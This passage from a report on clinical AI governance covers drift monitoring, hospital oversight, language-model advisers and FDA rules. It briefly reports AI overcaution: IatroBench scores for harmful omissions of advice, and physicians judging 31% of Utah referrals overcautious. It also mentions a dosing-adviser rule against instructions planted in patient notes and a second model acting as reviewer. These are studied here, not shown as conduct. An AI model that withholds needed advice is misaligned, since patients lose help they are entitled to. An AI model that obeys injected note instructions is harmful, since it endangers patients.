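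The approval in round 9 is questionable for a different reason. Specificity had fallen from 0.933 to 0.856, so false alerts per 1,000 patients without sepsis had risen from 67 to 144. The rules compared sensitivity, but not specificity, with the first approved version, and the minimum specificity of 0.60 was far too low to flag the change. On a ward already struggling with alerts, staff might respond to fewer of them after this update.

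The AUROC stayed between 0.912 and 0.924 in every round, including round 10. Each new version therefore ranked patients about as well as the last, and most of the change in sensitivity and specificity came from where retraining had placed the cut-off. Resetting the cut-off, a milder response than discarding the model, might have made the rejected version acceptable. However, AEGIS adds each batch to the training set regardless of the decision about the model. After round 10, just over half of the training records were corrupted, so the next version would have been trained on bad data.

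In a second test, AEGIS governed a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The score measured the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. A new version had to score at least 0.676, and no lower than the last released version, on a golden set of 200 patients scanned after treatment. AEGIS rejected the first two versions, approved the next five, and rejected the last five as scans from before surgery made up a growing share of the training data. The golden set had no scans from before surgery, so any improvement on them did not count towards approval.

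Afdideh and colleagues consider an alarm in round 3 a correct warning of a shift in the data. The model had scored 0.745 on the newest batch and 0.748 on the previous one. With about 200 patients per batch and scores that varied this widely, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.03, ten times as large. They recommend confidence intervals for samples smaller than about 500, but compared plain averages in this test. A hospital that followed the same rule would spend much of its time investigating differences caused by chance.

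### Who decides in a hospital

A hospital usually can't retrain software it buys, but it can decide whether to install an update, which patients to use the tool for, and when to stop using it. Someone has to have the authority to make each of these decisions.

England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Both require a risk assessment and a clinical safety officer, a clinician responsible for this work. Each side keeps a hazard log, a list of ways the software could harm patients, with the causes, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The hospital's log has to cover problems that the manufacturer cannot know about, such as a ward with nobody free to answer sepsis alerts at night.

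The standards have less legal force than some official descriptions suggest. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that the 2018 versions remain in force and that health bodies must "have regard to" them. Yet the review's overview calls the standards mandatory, and NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the standards are legally required. Since July 2025 the law has allowed such standards to impose a duty to comply, and since February 2026 it has allowed that duty to cover IT suppliers. Future revisions will probably use these powers.

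NHS England consulted on revising the standards between 29 June and 11 September 2026. All 11 focus groups held beforehand said the standards lacked requirements on AI governance. Participants also wanted stronger monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply.

Hospitals have good reason to check a supplier's safety documents, whatever their exact duty to do so. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of guidance on software that writes up consultations, cites an English report that places liability for a non-compliant product on the organisation or individual using it.

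In the United States, hospitals have more freedom to design their own arrangements. Duke Health uses a committee that reviews each algorithm at set milestones. Afdideh and colleagues contrast this approach with their own automated rules. *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma*, from the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, advises hospitals to set clear policies on AI use, record when AI informs a diagnosis, and make sure clinicians understand the tool's limitations. Without that record, a hospital may be unable to find the patients affected by a failure.

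A committee is well suited to approving a tool but too slow to stop one in the middle of the night. It makes sense to let one senior person on duty suspend a tool immediately, and to require the clinical safety officer and the department that uses it to agree before it restarts. Because suspending a tool also carries risk, the same person should have the authority to start the fallback and call in extra staff. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a committee that names accountable owners, as well as a pre-agreed plan for returning to an earlier version.

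It also calls for renewed validation after any material update. A regulator may not have examined every new version, because a US manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can make the changes specified in that plan without a new submission. Before installing an update, the hospital could run it silently alongside the current version, choose a new cut-off and revise the hazard log. The hospital can do this only if the vendor gives notice and keeps the old version available, so the contract should require both.

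### Reporting incidents

Staff can report a suspected AI error through the hospital's ordinary safety reporting system. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes US health systems adding ways to flag AI's involvement. A useful report includes the software version, the relevant inputs and output, and how the clinician interpreted them, so that investigators can reconstruct the event.

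Individual hospitals may see too few reports to recognise a pattern. ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, a confidential service that has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972, expanded in August 2026 to cover AI errors and near misses. ECRI staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue hazard reports to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when they identify a risk.

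Voluntary reports depend on somebody noticing the error. ECRI asked 124 people, mostly quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. About 31% said yes, 34% said no and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and cannot give an error rate, but the large share of people who were unsure suggests that voluntary reports will miss many errors.

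Gradual decline is even harder to report. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events in the US regulator's database. The review found that drift cannot be entered there because it is not an adverse event. If a sepsis score's sensitivity drops from 60% to 50%, each additional missed case looks like an ordinary missed case. Incident reports can expose a sudden or bizarre fault, but hospitals need statistical monitoring to detect gradual ones.

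### What hospitals do in practice

Hospitals commonly monitor AI tools after deployment, but the monitoring is often limited. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% did some monitoring in 2024, mostly without continuous checks for drift. It also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment.

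Checks before launch seem more common. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 US health care leaders in May and June 2026. Among organisations using AI from outside suppliers, 92% said they had evaluated it. But the leaders meant different things by validation, and some meant only that the tool worked smoothly in daily practice.

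*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a 46-item checklist developed from problems at George Eliot Hospital in England, and uses it to rate how ready two AI projects were when they started. The table shows six of the checklist's eight areas.

| Area | Fracture detection | Prostate MRI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information governance and ethics | 100% | 100% | None |
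| Clinical safety and accountability | 86% | 71% | Whom to call when AI and clinician disagree |
| Operational and technical integration | 80% | 60% | Unclear fallback |
| Local validation | 67% | 50% | Performance in local patients and subgroups |
| Workforce readiness | 60% | 40% | Training, including on automation bias |
| Monitoring and stop rules | 40% | 20% | Drift checks and criteria for suspension |

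Staff rated their own projects, and the monitoring scores rest on only five items. Adesuyi and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise is also circular, because a checklist built from a hospital's past omissions is bound to find them. It cannot show how common these gaps are elsewhere. The contrast between areas is still informative, since both projects had complete paperwork on information governance but neither had adequate rules for stopping. For years hospitals have had to account for how they handle patient data, but they may never have been asked for a stop rule.

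*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The article does not name the review, so the claim is unconfirmed. Yesil also concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which goes further than the finding supports. A study can leave out a hospital's oversight arrangements because it ended at launch or because its subject was accuracy. Even if the count is right, it is evidence of poor reporting and only weak evidence that hospitals have no oversight.

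### Can small hospitals afford it?

A small hospital may have no data scientist, and its clinical safety officer may already oversee many other systems. Of the 27 leaders interviewed in the United States, 11 named money, time, staff or other resources as a main obstacle to their AI plans. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) warns that smaller organisations may still have to set up their own governance. Afdideh and colleagues did not measure the computing, storage or staff time that AEGIS would require, so it is unknown whether a small hospital could run it.

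Sharing the statistical work would solve part of the problem. With five alerts a week, the control chart described earlier took about 31 weeks to detect a drop in positive predictive value. Ten such hospitals could pool their results and detect the same drop in about three weeks, provided the fault affects all of them, as a bad update would. If the score fails at only one hospital, the pooled chart will probably miss it, just as a hospital-wide chart can miss a failure in one age group. Each hospital would still need simple local checks, such as counting its alerts and looking for missing inputs.

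Hospitals could also share people and procedures. George Eliot Hospital plans to test its checklist with the three other trusts in its group, and such a group could employ one monitoring team. Fang and colleagues propose making vendors enable performance monitoring, which would shift some of the cost to them, although vendors have an interest in favourable results. ECRI's network already pools incident reports without charging the hospitals that send them.

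The fallback is much harder for hospitals to share than the monitoring. A regional team could tell a small hospital that its sepsis score had failed, but the hospital's own ward nurses would have to resume the checks. A hospital without enough nurses for this should solve the problem before relying on the score.

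## Setting limits on language-model advisers

A sepsis score is always a number, and the AI Clinician could choose only among 25 combinations of doses. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and writes its answer piece by piece, can recommend anything that can be put into words. About two thirds of American physicians already use such models, according to *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025).

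### Why free text is hard to limit

A filter can remove forbidden doses from 25 options only if those options are listed in advance, and free text has no such list. To build a safety benchmark, Wu and colleagues asked eight models for good and bad ways to manage 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The models produced 17,278 options, which the researchers reduced to 4,249 by merging similar ones. A filter would need a new list for each new patient.

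The models' answers also vary with details that should not matter. For each case, specialists picked ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, and every model did worse on the altered cases. A test on one description of a patient is therefore weak evidence about how the model will respond to another.

Filters also cannot catch errors of omission, such as failing to mention a possible brain haemorrhage in an answer about a sudden, severe headache, because they can block only what the model has written.

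The model may also change. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat. Halfway through the study, they replaced the underlying model with a faster one because responses had become slow. They expected little loss of performance. Such a change would make a hospital's earlier test results out of date, and a hospital that uses a supplier's model over the internet may have no say in it.

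### Counting harmful advice and omissions

In the NOHARM benchmark, three physicians rated each of the 4,249 options from 1 to 9 on how far its benefits outweigh its harms. An answer contains an error of omission if it leaves out an option rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four widely used clinical tools. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Giving no advice would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested.

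The omission count probably overstates the number of omissions that would matter in a tool that advises doctors. The scoring software often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. On the other hand, severe errors may be undercounted, because an error was classed as severe only if all three raters agreed.

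Patients who ask a model directly have no doctor to supply what its answer leaves out. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions.

### Restricting topics and sources

Patients do not always keep to a topic restriction. Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnancy and mental health from their study, and screened patients by the recorded reason for their appointment. Two of the 114 patients who started a chat still wanted help with an excluded topic. A physician was watching every chat, but an unsupervised system would have had to detect the change of subject itself.

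Overly strict limits can cause harmful omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from missing advice on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behaviour less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. Excessive caution may be the reason, though the scores do not establish this.

Another option is to make the model search a library of approved sources and build its answer from what it finds. The four clinical tools in NOHARM work this way, and they had the lowest rates of severe error. The tools also have instructions tailored to medicine, so the library may not be the only reason for the low rates.

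An answer can follow approved guidance and still be unsafe. AI Consult is a language-model adviser used in clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Kenya. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from an early version. The reviewers found that 99% of its answers agreed with local guidelines, but 115 (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation.

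### A specification for a dosing adviser

Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, write out rules for an adviser that answers questions about a patient's record and may suggest doses. They offer it as an illustration, not as a working system. Software can check part of each rule:

| Rule | What software can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Every dose recommendation cites an approved pharmacology source, in an edition from late 2025 or later | Whether the citation exists and the edition is recent enough | Whether the source supports this dose for this patient |
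| Information about one patient never appears in a session about another | Whether the adviser is opening the right patient's record | Whether somebody filed a note in the wrong record |
| The system compares each recommendation with the patient's allergies and current drugs, and blocks it if there is a known conflict | Whether the conflict is on a list | Allergies and drugs missing from the record |
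| The protections hold even if a note in the record contains instructions aimed at the model | Whether the checks ran, whatever the note contained | Whether the note led to a bad dose that passes the checks |
| The medical director and the head of information security approve each version | Whether both approvals are on file | Whether either of them examined the rules carefully |

These checks can be strict only if they run outside the model. Kumar and Jha argue that a rule that works only when the system cooperates describes intended behaviour without constraining it. An instruction in the model's prompt is such a rule.

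The software also has to recognise a dose recommendation that contains neither a drug name nor a number, such as "You could double tonight's dose". A developer can avoid this problem by making the model enter the drug, dose, route and interval in separate fields and showing clinicians only doses entered that way.

Suppose a clinician asks the adviser for a vancomycin dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and it recommends 10 grams every 12 hours instead of 1 gram. It cites an approved page on vancomycin, and the patient has no relevant allergy or interacting drug. The recommendation passes every rule in the table because none of them limits the size of a dose. A maximum dose, like those set in infusion pumps, would stop it.

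The same maximum would allow 1 gram every 12 hours, which suits many adults but could be far too much for this patient. To detect the error, the specification would need a rule based on kidney function, and another for when the latest kidney test is old or missing. It would also need a rule requiring the adviser to recommend blood tests to monitor the drug's level, since nothing in the table would detect that this recommendation was missing.

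Dose checks address only a small part of the problem for a general adviser. Of the 115 harmful answers from the early version of AI Consult, only six involved an incorrect or unsafe dose. An inappropriate drug was the problem in 54, some of which an allergy or interaction check might have caught. In 37, the model left out a critical possible diagnosis.

### A second model as reviewer

Another language model can read free text that a fixed rule cannot interpret. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, used one to build a guardrailed version of AMIE, which takes a patient's history but must not give that patient a diagnosis or any treatment advice. It works in four steps:

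1. One model interviews the patient.
2. A second model screens each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains individual advice, the model revises it, making at most three attempts so that the patient does not wait too long.
3. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads and edits these, then either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

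The system broke the no-advice rule in six of 60 simulated consultations with actors, a compliance rate of 90%. Under the same rule, nurse practitioners and physician assistants complied 92% of the time and primary care physicians 72%, so people find it difficult too. A second model can make forbidden advice rarer, but it cannot guarantee its absence the way a filter can by deleting an option from a list.

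Wu and colleagues tested teams of models that reviewed or combined each other's answers. Teams did better than a single model only when a strong model made the final decision, and some did worse. Mixing models from different companies worked better than having one company's models review their own work, which suggests that models from the same company make more of the same mistakes. Even models with different designs can miss the same thing, as those monitoring the brain-scan software did.

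### Abstention and clinician sign-off

A model could decline to answer when it is unsure, but Wu and colleagues note that language models cannot reliably signal their uncertainty. The guardrailed AMIE avoids this problem by leaving every decision to a physician. Physicians took about 40% less time to review a case than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

The physicians did little to improve the diagnoses when they reviewed them. They approved the system's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93% of cases. Their edits made the diagnosis worse in 22% of cases and better in only 7%, perhaps because the system's first choice was already correct in 82%. The system asked about only 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, though this was more than either group of clinicians asked about. A physician who reads only the note and the transcript cannot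 know how the patient would have answered the questions it didn't ask. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way and that the study probably underestimates them.

A planned review step also doesn't always happen. In the Boston study with real patients, physicians were supposed to read AMIE's summary before each appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported not having had a chance to. The physicians who supervised the chats live never had to stop one, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%.

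Trials with planted errors have shown that physicians adopt some of a language model's wrong advice. They also discard good advice. Wu and colleagues randomly varied whether 101 physicians could use AI on each of six cases. Physicians wrote better plans with AI, but they often left out the model's appropriate recommendations and still scored lower than many models working alone. If they had added all of the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the model's.

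### AI Consult in Kenya

Most of Penda Health's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship instead of a medical degree. The current version of AI Consult checks their notes in the background at several points in each visit. A green signal means no concerns, and a yellow one marks advice that the officer may read. A red signal opens a message that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer can still go ahead.

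*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, where Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes the underlying GPT-4o model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

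The raters saw only written notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. A green signal was also weak reassurance, because raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

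At first, clinicians with the tool left about as many red alerts unresolved as their colleagues without it, who were not shown the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis.

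Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Independent reviewers linked no serious adverse event to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

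An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel considered their response justified in 28%. By this measure, the clinicians' main failing was making too little use of good advice.

In the review of the early version, clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations. When the clinician's own notes contained a risk, the tool reduced it in only about a fifth of the records. The reviewers found no patients harmed as a result. That version gave advice only when a clinician asked for it, and people who ask for advice may be more willing to take it.

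The trial used a fixed release of GPT-4o and a fixed prompt, which makes the result easier to interpret. A newer model might do better, but Penda would have to test it to find out.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot with the start-up Doctronic goes beyond decision support. An AI system asks patients about their health, checks their prescription history and decides whether to renew a drug they already take. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and injections. The system may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system can send renewals in that class straight to a pharmacy and refer only uncertain cases to a physician.

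The system can only renew or refer, so its decisions are much easier to check than free text. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. The system referred the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 65 renewal recommendations for which physicians wanted more information and 87 referrals they considered overcautious.

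The 65 cases are not all errors, because a physician can want another test without finding the renewal dangerous. But the physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, and may not have known what it had failed to ask. A review of 250 renewals per class is also too small to detect rare harm reliably. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, a sample of 250 would have only a 22% chance of including even one.

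In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend its pilot of AI prescription renewals. It argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and possible interactions. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that if a patient mentions a headache or a rash, for example, a clinician would assess it as a possible side effect. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reports concern that people with addictions could manipulate the system, even though the pilot excludes commonly abused drugs.

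Michelle Mello of Stanford has criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. She also warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after launch, with less scrutiny than it first received. In July 2026, the board still wanted the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). That month, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Utah had waived legal requirements that would have prevented the pilot, and that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

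### Narrow limits or broad advice?

Penda's experience supports the argument that narrow limits discard much of the benefit of a general model. Before AI Consult, its clinics used written decision trees for some common conditions. With help from other quality work, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. But clinicians still made many errors in situations that the trees did not cover, and nobody could write a tree for every such situation. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says AI Consult helped find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

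Khlaaf makes the opposing argument that a tool with too many possible uses cannot be properly assessed. It took 29 physicians to annotate NOHARM's 100 cases, yet these cover only ten specialties and mostly puzzling outpatient problems, so they are little help in predicting how a model will advise on a deteriorating hospital patient. The Kenyan researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare outcomes such as death would take a trial of more than 100,000 patients, and the supplier could replace the model before such a trial ended.

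A partial solution is to limit what the software can do more tightly than what it can discuss. This matters most for agents, which are language models that can also operate other software. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, recommend restricting agents to predefined actions, such as searching records and retrieving guidelines, and requiring a clinician's approval for any high-impact action, such as changing a dose of warfarin. Software can block a drug order reliably because the order is a structured command, but it cannot reliably block a sentence of advice.

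Broad advice is easiest to justify when the model comments on a plan a clinician has already made, as AI Consult does. If the model overlooks something, the patient is usually no worse off than they would have been without the model, unless the clinician takes a green signal as proof that the plan is sound. A model that writes the plan, or acts without a clinician, needs a task narrow enough that someone can count its errors before patients depend on it.

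## How regulators define and police the permitted use

The legal counterpart of an admissible operating region is the intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what a tool is for, which patients it suits and who should operate it. The manufacturer chooses the wording, and the regulator judges whether the evidence supports it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also gives weight to the provider's stated purpose, treating an AI system as having a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

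A device's intended use restricts the manufacturer more than the clinician. In the United States, a company may not promote a device for a purpose that the FDA has not authorised, but federal law lets doctors use a legally marketed device in other ways on their own patients. Such off-label use can be good medicine, for example when a child needs a product that nobody has tested on children.

Software can be used off label without anyone choosing to do so. A doctor who prescribes a drug off label usually knows the patient's age and diagnosis, but a sepsis score labelled for adults may appear in a 15-year-old's record. Hospitals can also use software off label deliberately, for example by leaving low-scoring mammograms unread, as in the AI strategy of the Spanish trial.

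### When advice counts as a device

The FDA regulates decision support only if the software is legally a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets this exclusion. Software falls outside the device definition if it meets all four criteria:

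1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

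Software that analyzes mammograms or brain scans fails criterion 1, even if a radiologist can freely overrule it. For other data, much depends on how often measurements are taken. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, but a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Software that suggests intravenous fluids based on a daily blood test can qualify for the exclusion, while software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings cannot. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information and patterns.

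Criterion 4 depends largely on disclosure. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, the inputs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and which of a patient's data are missing. In one of its examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA considers it a device because the developer does not adequately disclose its inputs, the independence of its test data, or the variables that most influenced a recommendation. Disclosing these would apparently remove the software from FDA oversight without making it more accurate. Doctors might still be unable to check its advice, because a general description of a complex model doesn't tell them whether the advice is right for a particular patient.

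The FDA's examples of devices include sepsis alerts, while drug-interaction warnings are among its examples of software that can fall outside the definition of a device. Bayesian Health described its sepsis monitor, which the FDA cleared in April 2026, as the first continuous one with that type of clearance. If that is right, Epic's sepsis score had already reached hundreds of hospitals without it, so classifying a type of software as a device does not ensure that the FDA reviews every product.

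### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Under criterion 3, the FDA accepts software that offers options but treats software that issues a specific diagnosis or instruction as a device. Applied strictly, this would mean that when a patient's symptoms and blood tests pointed to one disease, a developer would have to add improbable diagnoses to the list to keep the software from being regulated as a device.

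The 2026 guidance avoids this through enforcement discretion. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The software is still legally a device, so the agency could change its policy without new legislation. The guidance gives examples but no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate. Several insulin doses might suit the same patient, for instance, but a dosing adviser would normally show just one.

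The FDA pairs its examples with similar software that it would continue to oversee:

| No enforcement intended | FDA oversight continues | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
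| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | Urgency and data |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Data |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image | Data |

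The FDA oversees urgent uses because of automation bias, arguing that people rely more heavily on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider other information. This is a good reason to oversee urgent tools, but it does not show that clinicians will check suggestions from non-urgent ones. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had time to check and still followed planted errors.

The boundary is also vague because the guidance sets no number of hours or days at which a prediction becomes time-critical. It treats software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, but does not specify how far ahead the software predicts.

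Clinicians may also use a score for a more urgent purpose than its developer intended. An emergency doctor, for example, could use a long-term cardiovascular risk score to decide whether to send home a patient with chest pain. The score could still remain outside FDA oversight because its intended use is not urgent.

### Faults that nobody has to report

If software falls outside the device definition, the FDA does not review it before sale. The developer also has no duty under the device rules to report malfunctions or seek permission for changes. In practice, the FDA treats software under enforcement discretion in much the same way.

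Suppose an update corrupts the drug list in an interaction checker, and warnings about one dangerous combination stop appearing at 200 hospitals. If the checker were regulated as a device, its manufacturer would have to report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again, and the FDA could warn other hospitals. Because it isn't, its developer has no such duty, and each hospital might have to discover the fault for itself.

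The 2016 law lets the US health secretary bring a type of software back under the device rules, after a comment period, if the secretary finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That finding requires evidence, but ECRI warned in August 2026 that no central system tracks how often healthcare AI tools produce wrong or misleading output. In ECRI's survey, the AI tools people encountered most often were software that writes up consultations (37%), decision support built into health records (31%) and language-model assistants (31%). Many of these may fall outside the device definition.

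### Permission for changes in advance

A device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A new version that passes the tests can go on sale without another submission. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them.

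For example, a hypothetical plan for a sepsis score might allow yearly retraining on the same inputs if sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 60% and false alerts rise by no more than 10%. Extending the score to children would need a new submission. Such a plan works like a safety envelope for new versions, but how well it protects patients depends on its tests. If the plan checked only sensitivity, it would allow an update like the one AEGIS approved in round 9 of its sepsis test, after which false alerts had more than doubled.

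A change plan is harder to write for software built on another company's language model. The supplier may replace the model without telling the manufacturer what has changed, and the manufacturer cannot describe in advance a change that the supplier will design.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including large language models. It proposes to assess the risk of each function by how severe the harm would be if somebody relied on a wrong output and by how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence. The last two examples in the table are illustrations based on prescription renewal.

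| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Gives a risk score for a future cardiovascular event |
| Action-directing | Tells a patient to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking with professional supervision | Prepares a prescription renewal for a physician to approve |
| Fully autonomous | Sends the renewal straight to a pharmacy |

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes the FDA's concern that chatbots may become more directive as a conversation continues. For example, a chatbot might begin with general facts about blood pressure and, ten messages later, tell the patient to stop taking a drug. A written intended use cannot prevent this, so the software would have to detect the change during the conversation.

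The FDA is considering a competency assessment before sale, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Developers would first use benchmarks to test clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and other abilities, then confirm the results in clinical or realistic conditions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists options from tests on past patient data to silent deployment and prospective studies, and adds that not every device would need a prospective trial. Developers would set the acceptance criteria in advance, but Lenz objects that the paper does not discuss how to derive them for a device whose outputs vary and whose design may keep changing.

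The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarks and clinicians' review of a sample of cases. This might be the only practical way to assess software with so many possible outputs, but reviewing samples is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose a chatbot makes one dangerous error in every 1,000 consultations, and clinicians review 100 consultations a month. They would have about a 10% chance of seeing such an error each month, so finding the first one would take about ten months on average. If the chatbot handles 10,000 consultations a month, it would make about 100 dangerous errors in those ten months.

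Lenz doubts that the FDA will make this trade, because the agency has offered it for other devices but been reluctant to adopt it in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, a question the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open.

Under another proposal, developers of general-purpose models would file confidential information with the FDA, and device manufacturers could refer to it in their own applications. Filing would not authorise a model for medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

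The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, although many American doctors already consult language models.

### What authorisation establishes

FDA authorisation rarely means that anyone has tested whether an AI device improves patients' health. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) examined every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

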